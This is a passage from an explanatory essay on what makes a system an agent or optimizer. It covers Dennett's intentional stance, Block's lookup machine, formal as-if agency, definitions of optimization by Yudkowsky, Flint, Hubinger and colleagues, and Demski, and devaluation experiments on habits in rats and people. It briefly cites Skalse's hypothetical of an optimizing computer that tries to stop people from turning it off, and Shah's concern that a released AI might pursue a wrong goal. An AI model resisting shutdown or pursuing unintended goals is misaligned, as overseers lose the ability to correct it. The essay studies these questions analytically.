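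He applied the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell comes on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it was if exactly two are on, and otherwise goes off. From the physical stance, anyone can calculate the grid's future without error by applying this rule. Yet people who study the game soon start talking about gliders, five-cell shapes that travel diagonally across the grid, and predict collisions between them without calculating each cell.

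Mathematicians have proved that a computer can be built from such shapes, and it could run a chess program. By one estimate, a self-reproducing pattern that includes such a computer would cover about ten trillion cells. Someone who realised that the pattern was playing chess could predict the grid's future by looking for a good move, which would be vastly quicker than following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might wreck the machine. Dennett thought beliefs and desires are real in the same way as this chess pattern.

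### Is it only a matter of convenience?

Critics objected that Dennett had made it a matter of convenience whether something has a mind, and his own words had encouraged them. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and that the choice of stance is pragmatic. He later answered that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but not whether it works. Astrology is also a way of predicting people, but Dennett pointed out in 1991 that nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, only by selling them. It fails however many people find it convenient.

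Dennett did leave some room for choice between interpretations. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret the behaviour of a woman named Ella. Both predict it well over the years, and each attributes his failures to noise. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Brown was right in that case, but Jones may have been right in as many others, and studying the failures may not help either of them improve his interpretation. Dennett held that the patterns they describe could then be equally real, with no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was Ella's. An observer would have to choose between them on practical grounds.

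The philosopher Jerry Fodor would not accept this, because he thought beliefs were real only if they corresponded to structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. On his view, examining those structures could show whether Brown or Jones was right. Dennett thought some version of that theory might turn out to be true, but he denied that the success of the intentional stance proved it. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in a bird represents those principles, and natural selection might have shaped rational behaviour in a similar way.

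The charge of convenience is partly right. How well an interpretation predicts does not depend on anyone's convenience, but the choice between two that predict equally well may. The second premise also leaves open what "cheaper" means. It could refer to the length of a description or to the time it takes to use, and a shorter description can take longer to use.

### A machine that looks up every answer

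The best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour involves an imaginary machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block considered the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined an hour-long typed conversation. Only finitely many exchanges could be typed in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

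The machine stores this list. When a person types a sentence, it finds the exchanges that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the exchanges that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even if only one was intelligent, because they could process information differently.

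The machine's history does not explain the difference. Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers whose cleverness it could reproduce.

The list would be impossibly long. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ exchanges of a hundred sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The number is so large because each exchange contains many sentences, and the same growth occurs in a thermostat whose output depends on many past readings. A table of 401 entries could give the heater's output for every tenth of a degree from 0 to 40, and nobody would think that using the table changed anything important. But if the output depended on the last hundred readings, the table would need about 10²⁶⁰ entries.

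At a conference in 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of the paper by proposing an added condition, so that a system would be intelligent if it responded sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion. Block replied that the condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has conceded his point. He also argued that if the method need only delay the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed version of his machine might pass, and that if it must avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, since our brains may also only delay it.

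To the objection that his memorising machine is impossible, Block replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough for that. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, defends behavioural tests on the ground that no memorising machine could pass one. The two positions are compatible, because if no such machine can exist, sensible conversation is excellent evidence of intelligence even if intelligence is something other than the ability to converse sensibly.

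Dennett's own argument seems to imply that the machine has beliefs. Describing it as a talkative aunt with certain opinions would be far shorter than the list and would often predict its replies, so the machine appears to meet his first two premises. He could accept that it has beliefs, which most people find absurd, or add the condition on method and give up the claim that nothing further is needed. *True Believers* does say that his criterion severely constrains the internal workings of any genuine believer. But this constraint comes from what it takes to produce such behaviour in practice, and Block's machine is a hypothetical case that ignores practical limits.

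### New conditions

Another objection is that the intentional stance may give no reason to trust predictions about situations nobody has observed yet. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised it in 2021 on the research website Alignment Forum, in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay about Dennett by the pseudonymous jbkjr. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe often predict that a system will do something new after its release because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Shah asked why these predictions should hold in circumstances unlike any in which people have tested them, if having a goal just means being predictable from the intentional stance. He thought the answer had to come from elsewhere, such as the system's mechanism or the way training shapes it.

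A month of 5-degree nights, for example, would support the claim that the jammed heater from the first section is aiming at 20 degrees, but the first colder night would count against it.

jbkjr replied that we can require an intentional description to predict well in new conditions too. To build one that does, we would need assumptions about what goes on inside the system. These assumptions would explain why the description carries over, but the stance would still define what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed.

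That settles the question of definition but makes the stance somewhat less useful. If a goal has to predict behaviour in untested conditions, past success no longer establishes that a system has one. Dennett had a partial answer for living things. He expected natural selection to have made their responses appropriate to the more common events in their environment. This gives less assurance about rare events, because selection has had little chance to shape responses to them.

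### Why everything seems to qualify

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to every course of events in which the system does what it actually does and 0 to all others. By this standard, even a lectern or a falling stone is an ideal decision-maker.

McGregor and colleagues made this problem precise. They study as-if agency, which a system has if it behaves as an ideally rational agent would, regardless of what happens inside it. A thermostat can have as-if agency even if the sceptics are right that thermostats are not truly agents.

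In this framework, the system receives one of a finite set of inputs at each time step and produces one of a finite set of actions. The observer, who knows the system's policy, attributes an environment to it. This environment takes in the system's actions and returns inputs. At each step it also produces a signal indicating whether success has occurred, which the system never receives. The system's attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. If its policy gives the highest possible probability of that, the observer may treat it as having the beliefs and goal represented by the environment.

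The attributed environment stands for what the system supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the real one. It also combines belief and goal in a way that makes them hard to separate. The thermostat with the faulty sensor, which leaves the room at 16.7 degrees, shows why combining them is reasonable. We could say that it wants 20 degrees and believes the room is two degrees warmer than it is, or that it wants 18 and is right about the temperature. Both descriptions predict the same heating every night.

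Every policy is optimal for some environment. If a system fails whatever it does, then all policies do equally well, including choosing actions by coin toss. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that its policy is optimal in this trivial sense.

A stricter requirement is that some environment make a policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that exactly the deterministic policies, those that involve no chance, meet this requirement. For example, a simple thermostat heats after a "cold" reading and switches off after a "warm" one. The attributed environment can choose each reading by tossing a coin and give the system a one-half chance of success at every step, but no chance once it has broken the thermostat's rule. A system that always follows the rule is certain to succeed eventually. One that first breaks it at the tenth step fails if the first nine steps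 bring no success, which has a probability of 1 in 512. Only the thermostat's policy is therefore optimal, and the same construction works for any deterministic system.

A policy that involves chance cannot be the only optimal policy. It is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs, so if the mixture is optimal, each deterministic policy in it is optimal too.

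These results count against the idea that agents can be recognised by some special feature of their behaviour. Any behaviour is optimal for some goal, and requiring it to be uniquely optimal excludes only chance behaviour.

### Updating beliefs that nobody may have

The framework also specifies how attributed beliefs may change. In ordinary Bayesian filtering, an agent assigns probabilities to something hidden, such as which of two rooms it is in, and revises them after each action and input. McGregor and colleagues found that attributed beliefs can always follow a slightly different rule, called value-laden filtering, in which each revision also assumes that success has not yet occurred. The system cannot know this, and it may be false.

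In their example, the first step leads either to success and environment X or to failure and environment Y, and the system cannot tell X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B brings success in Y. Suppose X has a probability of 0.9. Taking B guarantees at least one success, because a system in X has already succeeded, whereas taking A gives at least one success with a probability of only 0.9. Ordinary filtering still seems to favour A, because it makes X much more likely than Y. Under value-laden filtering, the system is assumed not to have succeeded yet, which implies that it is in Y and should take B.

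We can also describe the same system by changing the environment we attribute to it so that success can happen only once. Ordinary filtering then works. We would then attribute to the system a belief that it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to gain, rather than certainty that it is in Y. Both descriptions fit everything the system does, so its behaviour does not determine how confident it is.

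*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper that contains the proofs, derives the rule from a version of Bellman's principle, which says that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the situation it starts from. The rule can fail when the system has limited abilities. For example, suppose a driver must pass the first exit and take the second to get home, but cannot remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off or always drives on, she never gets home. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, she gets home with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one quarter when p is one half. So the only optimal policy for a system without memory may be random. McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem of this kind, no beliefs attributed to the system update by value-laden filtering.

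### What the theorem leaves out

McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They can identify the goals and beliefs consistent with a policy, but have no way to say which are better or more natural. One can always credit a system with the belief that it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success, but they doubt that this would ever help explain a real agent.

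Such a belief has the same fault as the lectern's. To state it, we must already know the whole policy, so it saves us no work and predicts nothing new. The theorem therefore refutes only accounts that require nothing more than consistency with some goal. Dennett also required the description to be useful, and his answer to triviality depends on that requirement. He gave no numerical threshold for it, but later researchers have tried to supply numbers, as a later section explains. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can remember and compute, which they have only begun to study.

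The framework also cannot represent the form in which a system holds its view of the world. A person may think that a jar holds seven biscuits but have no view on whether that number squared is 49. Both statements describe the same jar, so the framework cannot distinguish between them. The form matters for explaining delays and mistakes, such as why a person who has just counted the biscuits may need a moment to work out the square.

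## What counts as optimization

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so a useful definition of optimization has to require more. One approach is to measure how unlikely the outcome would have been by chance. Another is to check whether the system would still reach the outcome after a disturbance, and a narrower one is to check whether something inside the system searches for it. A system can meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

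### How small a target

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, measured optimization by the size of the target that a process hits. His calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a way of counting them. We count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred and divide by the total number. If this fraction is p, the optimization power in bits is

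log₂(1/p)

An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been at least as good. For example, ten coins can show 1,024 combinations of heads and tails. Someone who wants as many heads as possible and turns all ten coins heads up scores 10 bits. Eleven combinations have at least nine heads, so nine heads score about 6.5 bits.

Yudkowsky's score does not measure effort. In the comments on the essay, a reader imagined two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many. Finding the highest point scores the same in both, although a climber who always walks uphill will reach it in the first and may get stuck on a lower peak in the second. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the target, not how hard it would be for a particular kind of search to find.

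The score also depends on what would have happened by chance. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) considers the idea that a one-in-a-million outcome would take a million random tries to match, and objects that nobody has said exactly what a random try is. If someone throws ten fair coins, the probability that all ten land heads is 1 in 1,024, so that result scores 10 bits. If each coin is biased to land heads nine times in ten, the probability is about 35 per cent and the same result scores only 1.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the assumption explicit with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if we don't act or if we take some default action. Somebody still has to choose that default.

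We may not know what a process prefers. Someone who flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumbled sequence could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would count as 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's answer resembles Dennett's test for real patterns. Stating the supposed preference must shorten the description of what happens, and naming a jumbled sequence takes about 30 bits, so it saves nothing. He also required that no better description leave out optimization. A coin that always lands heads fails this requirement, because "it always lands heads" describes the flips just as well without saying that the coin wants to.

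This last condition makes optimization depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepted that a sufficiently powerful mind, like Nozick's Martians, would not need to regard people as optimizing anything. His definition in *Optimization*, which he revised in May 2026, still describes optimization as a viewpoint we take on a process, but it also mentions a search for plans predicted to hit an unlikely target. Whether a process contains such a search does not depend on our viewpoint.

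Yudkowsky thought that a highly optimized outcome was strong evidence of an optimization process. Another reader pointed out that we have to compare how probable the outcome is with an optimizer and without one. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence that there was no optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 times.

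### A bottle cap and a liver

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples to definitions of optimization that compare an outcome with what would have happened otherwise. One is a bottle cap, which keeps in water that might otherwise spill or evaporate and end up almost anywhere. If the bottle takes up a thousandth of a closed cupboard, and each molecule could otherwise be anywhere in the cupboard, the cap scores about 10 bits of optimization per molecule, or more than 10²⁶ bits for a litre, even though it only sits there.

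Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the bottle cap, because "a rigid object that fits the bottle" describes it more simply than any account of its goals. Filan was uneasy about relying on this condition because he thought a program might still be an optimizer even if anyone with its source code could easily predict what it would do next.

He therefore looked for something hard to describe simply, and chose his own liver. Without a working liver he would die, and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, hardly anything else his liver could do would make him much richer. But it seems absurd to say the liver is optimizing his bank balance. It breaks down waste products and makes proteins, and he earns money because he is alive.

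Filan concluded that a definition of optimization should refer to a system's internal details, partly because he wanted to be able to inspect a program before it runs and tell whether it performs optimization.

### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a broad set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a small set of target states despite perturbations (disturbances to its state). The definition applies to the whole system instead of its parts, so it covers both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. One example is a team of builders shut in with timber, food and a blueprint. The builders, materials and site together move towards a state with a house that matches the blueprint. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back the next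 day.

Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many aspects of the state someone can disturb, and how severely, without changing where the system ends up. Duality is the extent to which we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. Retargetability is the extent to which a tiny physical change can give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. A robot moving a vase is high in duality because we can point to the robot and to the vase. It is also easy to retarget, because changing a few memory cells would make the robot take the vase somewhere else.

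The program that computes the square root of two is an optimizing system, since its later steps bring the estimate back toward the root if someone overwrites it. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable mid-calculation. This one is robust only to changes in the estimate, and scrambling its instructions would still ruin it. Changing the 2 in its error function to a 3 would retarget it to the square root of three, about 1.732. Flint's version stops when the slope falls below a hundred-millionth, so its target is not a single number but a small set of states in which the estimate is less than a billionth above or below the root.

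Flint also counts a ball in a valley as weak optimization, although Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but not if it is reshaped into a cube, which would not roll. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier built across the slope. Flint regards the system with the robot as a stronger optimizing system because it withstands more kinds of disturbance, with a continuous range of cases in between. But the robot also makes the system more fragile in one way, because a single wrong bit in its code could disable it, and reversing a sign could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

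A tree grows to full size from a seed or sapling, and can grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down. Flint finds no division in it between an optimizer and what is optimized. Natural selection shaped the species, but it is not part of the plot of ground where this tree grows. DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and damage to the DNA in a few cells hardly affects the tree. For the same reason, he says, giving the tree leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. This is true of a grown tree, but every later cell would inherit a change made in the single cell from which the tree develops, so a system can become harder to retarget as it grows.

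Flint does not count a satellite in orbit as an optimizing system, because a small push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Later in the essay he contradicts this by listing a satellite among systems that settle into a repeating cycle of target states, but the exclusion is right for an orbit without friction. If we include the thin air that slows low satellites, they all eventually fall to Earth, and the satellite becomes an optimizing system with a target its owners don't want. If we add thrusters that correct its course, the original orbit becomes the target.

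He also excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table. They eventually stop, but moving one before then changes where they come to rest. However, if the target is any arrangement in which every ball is still, the balls reach it from any start, even if someone moves one along the way. This target is also small, because it allows only one of the countless velocities each ball could have. Whether the table meets the definition therefore depends on which states we choose as the target.

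### Attractors, entropy and orderings

A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that his definition describes what mathematicians already call an attractor, and that it omits learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer towards an outcome in many worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, runaway global warming counts as optimization as much as anything a person plans.

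The second law of thermodynamics poses another problem. The disorder, or entropy, of a closed system tends to grow, so a sealed building site would eventually decay into a uniform gas. Flint suggests that the definition could assume an outside source of power or set a time limit. The law does not prevent optimization in the meantime. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who forces a switch into the position they want in exchange for some waste heat that they don't care about. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) lists the same exchange as one of three ways an agent can reduce entropy in one part of the world without reducing the total.

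A fixed target also doesn't suit every goal. Someone who wants to be as rich as possible has no final bank balance to reach. *Optimization*, by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, covers this case by calling a system optimizing when it climbs a given ordering of its states. But for any sequence of states, we can invent an ordering that it climbs, just as we can invent a utility function for any behaviour. Dovetail lists this among the difficult cases in *Defining optimization*, which also says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. The group counts simple attractors as optimizers but finds agents more interesting.

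### Flint's answer to the counterexamples

The bottle cap does not meet Flint's definition. Water ends up in the capped bottle only if it starts there, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target, and the cap does not return any water that gets out.

Flint responds to the liver example by saying that a person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system, but that we cannot expect to say which part does the optimizing. He compares asking which part does it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Similarly, a car needs its fuel pump to move, but nobody thinks the pump alone is the source of its movement. Flint would ask only whether the whole system is optimizing, not whether the liver is an optimizer.

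This avoids the absurd conclusion but concedes more than necessary, because retargetability can distinguish the liver from other organs. Damage to the liver can stop someone from making money, but no small change to it would make them pursue fame just as persistently. A small change in the brain might, as when someone reads a book and changes their mind about what matters. The fuel pump and steering wheel of a car differ in the same way. The liver also belongs to a smaller optimizing system, since it helps return blood sugar to a narrow range. Filan had no objection to calling the liver an optimizer of something like blood sugar, only to saying that it optimizes his income.

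Flint's answer does not provide the test Filan wanted, either. To find out whether a program is part of an optimizing system, we need to know what would happen after many different disturbances, and reading the code may not reveal this.

### Searching by a represented criterion

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings. An optimizer searches through possible outputs, plans or other options for ones that score well on an objective function it represents explicitly. Two systems could therefore behave identically even if only one was an optimizer. The paper uses the bottle cap as an example. The cap is not an optimizer, but its designer was, because they searched among possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle.

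This definition separates what a system optimizes from what something else optimized it to do. Training adjusts a neural network until it labels pictures with few errors, but the trained network does not generally search for anything when it labels a picture. (A later section considers whether some trained networks contain optimizers.) Evolution gave plants responses that helped their ancestors reproduce, but Hubinger and colleagues do not think plants are trying to achieve anything. People also have such responses, but they can search among plans. Gradient descent counts as an optimizer because it searches for better values of adjustable numbers, so the square-root program meets both this definition and Flint's. The ball and the tree meet only Flint's.

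Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, behavioural objective, for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, to behave like a bottle cap, but this isn't useful to know. They expect an optimizer's behavioural objective to be more meaningful, because an optimizer keeps selecting its outputs by the same criterion. In a footnote, they call this a reasonable assumption but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

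Some calculations solve an optimization problem without search. To find the lowest point of (x − 3)² + 1, a program can work out the slope, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and solve for x, which gives 3. The program doesn't compare candidate values, and it has no running estimate that could recover from a disturbance, so it seems to fall outside both definitions even though its answer is optimal.

Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, pointed out in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) that people also use "optimizer" for systems that push their surroundings in a certain direction. A linear program solver might calculate the most profitable mix of products that a factory can make from its stock. It runs an optimization algorithm, but connecting its output to a robot's motors would not normally make the robot pursue anything. Skalse's opposite example is a simple learner that records in a table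 how well each action has worked in each situation. It comes to push its surroundings in a consistent direction, and he holds that it does so without an internal optimization algorithm. This is debatable, because such a learner usually compares the scores of the available actions and takes the highest, which is already a small search.

Skalse considered the objection that the solver also changes its surroundings, because it is a physical machine whose memory ends up in a particular state. He replied by comparing two computers that solve linear programs, one of which also tries to stop people from turning it off. He argued that they are different kinds of system, and that the one that does not resist being turned off might even be the better solver.

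### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that Hubinger and colleagues had defined only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process tries many options, evaluates them and keeps the best, and typically only the final choice matters. In control, a system acts while events are under way and has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can use its sensors to correct its course but cannot take back a turn.

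The difference between selection and control affects how we measure optimization power. A selection process has explicit options and an explicit way of scoring them, so we can compare its choice with a random one. A controller produces only one course of events, so to score it in bits we have to decide what else could have happened, and often what its target was.

Demski ordered some examples by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no real sensors or means of acting. A thermostat has both, and usually represents its target temperature somewhere. A plant works like a very complex thermostat, but no part of it seems to represent the target. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, though Demski guessed it steers by formula and does not search. A chess program is a controller, since it has to respond to each game as it unfolds, but it chooses every move by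 examining many possibilities. Only the chess program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and Demski thought systems begin to resemble agents somewhere earlier in this order.

A controller that searches usually does so inside a model of the world, so the result can be only as good as the model. A delivery robot with an old map may find the best route on the map and still arrive at a closed bridge. The map is a fair standard for the robot's search, but we have to judge its deliveries by what happens on the road.

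Demski tried several ways to distinguish selection from control precisely and was not fully satisfied with any of them. Perfect information does not turn control into selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Nor does control require that earlier choices affect later options. Someone choosing between slot machines may face the same odds on every pull, but each choice still matters because every pull costs money. The best criterion he found was whether every step matters, as in control, or only the final result, as in selection. Natural selection fits this criterion awkwardly, because it selects among organisms while they are living their lives. He also considered whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and ended by saying that he was probably still somewhat confused.

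*Optimisation*, a 2026 essay, makes a related distinction between two explanations for why something is very good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it achieves the outcome. The essay adds that many cases are a mixture. If a thermostat's makers tested several gains and kept the one that worked best, selection explains much of the thermostat's success, even though the thermostat predicts nothing.

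### The heated room under each definition

Whether the room from the first section counts as optimizing, and how strongly, depends on the preference, default and definition we choose. The room rests at 18.5 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside. Suppose its owner wants it as close to 20 as possible and has a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree from 0 to 40. Of the 401 possible readings, 31 are at least as close to 20 as 18.5 is, so the room scores about 3.7 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If the owner instead wants exactly 18.5 degrees, it scores 8.6 bits. If we use the unheated room as the default, the score is infinite under either preference, because that room would certainly be at 5 degrees. If we also require that no simpler description will do, the room is not optimizing at all, because the thermostat's rule predicts its temperature without reference to preferences.

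By Flint's definition, the room, heater and thermostat form an optimizing system, because the room's temperature recovers from any disturbance. The resting temperature varies a little with the weather, so the target has to be a small range. The system is easy to retarget, because turning the dial up by one degree raises the resting temperature by 0.9 degrees. The room warmed through a neighbour's wall is also an optimizing system, as is a room with no heating, which moves towards the outdoor temperature, though ten times more slowly. Installing a heater gives this existing optimizing system a new target and speeds up its return.

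None of these rooms contains an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it. The thermostat may represent its set point, but it calculates one output from one reading and never compares alternatives. A computer with a model of the walls could replace it. The computer would try thousands of heating levels in the model and score each using the room's final distance from 20 degrees and the heating penalty described in the first section. On a 5-degree night it would choose 1.35 degrees per hour, and in any weather the room would settle at the same temperature as with the thermostat. The computer is an optimizer under this definition, but someone who read the thermometer only after the room had settled could not tell which system was installed.

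In Demski's terms, the thermostat is a controller, while the computer selects a heating level inside its model and then uses it to control the room. The two would behave differently if the model were wrong. If the walls lost heat twice as fast as the computer assumes, it would still choose 1.35 degrees per hour, and the room would settle at 11.75 degrees. The thermostat considers no alternatives but responds to the actual temperature, so it would keep the room at 17.3 degrees.

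## What deliberate choice adds to error reduction

A rise in the price of gas could show whether a thermostat or a computer with a model controls the heated room. Suppose the price triples and the owner triples the heating penalty in the computer's score. On a 5-degree night, the computer would then choose a heating rate of 1.125 degrees per hour, and the room would settle at 16.25 degrees. The thermostat has no setting for the price of gas, so it would keep the room at 18.5 until someone worked out that the dial should be at 17.5 and turned it.

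Deliberate choice means selecting an action by representing its outcome, comparing alternatives and using the outcome's current value. The thermostat does none of this, because it responds only to the room's current temperature and has no record of what warmth or gas is worth. The computer does all three in a simple way. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer already requires search by a represented criterion, but that criterion can be out of date. Using current value is therefore a further condition, which an experimenter can test from outside by changing what an outcome is worth and watching what the system does next.

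### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for, and a control group to dislike the free food. When they let both groups press the lever without delivering any food (a test in extinction), the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

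This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes a common version with two groups. After training, rats in the "paired" group eat the pellets and are then injected with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Rats in the "unpaired" group get the same pellets and injections, but on different days. If the paired rats then press less than the unpaired ones, researchers call the pressing goal-directed. If both groups press equally, they call it a habit, a response triggered by the surroundings regardless of what its outcome is now worth.

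The test must be run in extinction, with the food withheld. Otherwise, a rat could press, taste a pellet, feel disgusted and learn to press less, and ordinary feedback would be enough to explain the change. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats pressed equally in extinction whether or not the experimenters had paired the pellets with illness, but that the groups differed as soon as pellets returned, so a test with food can be misleading. In extinction, a rat has no bad experience of pressing to learn from. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

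### How pressing becomes a habit

Long training can make rats insensitive to devaluation. Bouton reports that this happened after about 360 rewarded presses when rats could press freely throughout long sessions. But the number of rewards is not the only factor. When pressing produced food only during a 30-second tone, rats still pressed less after devaluation, even though they had completed 66 sessions and earned about 1,054 rewards.

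These rats had earned food during only about half the tones. When Bouton and his colleagues made every tone bring at least one pellet, while keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. This fits less well with the finding that when the signal was a lever sliding into the box instead of a tone, rats formed habits even if only half the signals led to food, perhaps because the lever was harder to ignore. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can also make habitual behaviour goal-directed again, which suggests that the animal had not lost its knowledge of the outcome.

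Other experiments suggest that habit is not simply the result of long practice. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* found that rats that had just drunk alcohol pressed less for it even after at least 100 training sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes insensitivity to devaluation at the start of learning. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice with extensive training kept pressing for a devalued reward, but their licking and their visits to the food tray remained sensitive to its value. An animal can apparently do one part of a task out of habit and another part for its outcome.

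The evidence in people is weaker still. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for two snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days pressed as much as before. Three later studies failed to reproduce the effect of training. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reports five failed attempts to create habits through repetition.

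Most participants in some of these replications did not adjust their pressing after either amount of training, and some researchers concluded that a single day had been enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that the devaluation had failed, because a person who is full may still want snacks to take home. They trained 107 students for one or three days with money as the reward, and then made one of the outcomes cost money. Most of the students responded to the change, and training length made no difference. Apparent habits were more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies and again found that apparent habits depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

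A failure to adjust is ambiguous unless the experimenter checks that the outcome has lost its value for each individual. People can still form habits. In some experiments, participants gave the practised response when they had to answer very quickly, but the currently correct one when they had more time.

### Food that comes anyway

Devaluation tests whether an animal uses the value of an outcome. A second test, contingency degradation, checks whether the animal knows that its action produces the outcome. The experimenter leaves the food as attractive as before but starts delivering it whether or not the animal acts.

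*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* gives typical numbers. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods. The first press in any period had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet, and a period without a press had the same chance of bringing one free. The difference that pressing makes is therefore

p(food | press) − p(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

Over 100 seconds, a rat can expect five pellets whether it presses throughout or does nothing. The rats also had sessions with another lever, which produced a different flavour of pellet. The free pellets in those sessions were still of the first flavour, so the rats could get the second only by pressing. The total amount of food was the same in both kinds of session, so a rat that tracked only the total would have no reason to treat the levers differently.

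Rats press less on a lever that no longer affects whether they get food. While food is still arriving, this could be simple feedback, because a learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting will see the two values gradually become equal. An experiment in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* distinguishes this explanation from deliberate choice. Some of the rats received a drug treatment aimed at connections between the thalamus and the cortex. With food available, both treated and untreated rats pressed less on the lever that no longer affected it. When the experimenters stopped all food and offered both levers, only the untreated rats still favoured the lever that had affected food delivery. The treated rats had adjusted their pressing while food was arriving, but they couldn't use what they had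 learned from it after it stopped.

According to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, an animal's action is goal-directed only if the animal is sensitive both to whether the outcome is currently a goal for it and to the causal relation between action and outcome. Okasha agrees with critics who find the causal requirement too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new pattern of cause and effect. He would instead require behaviour so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible, though he admits that this criterion is vaguer.

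Contingency degradation has not revealed habits in people either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. Participants with three days of training reduced their pressing as much as those with less training.

### Stored values and computed values

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between two ways of learning from reward. Model-free learning stores a value for each action and adjusts it after experience. Model-based learning stores what each action leads to and uses this to work out the action's value when choosing.

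Suppose a rat has two levers. The left lever drops a pellet into a tray, and the right lever fills the tray with sugar water. The rat then goes to the tray and eats or drinks. Pellets are worth 1 and sugar water 0.6. After long training, a model-free learner has stored values of 1 for pressing the left lever, 0.6 for pressing the right lever and 1 for finding a pellet in the tray. An experimenter then pairs pellets with illness in another room, so that eating one is now worth −1. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses this value to simulate devaluation.

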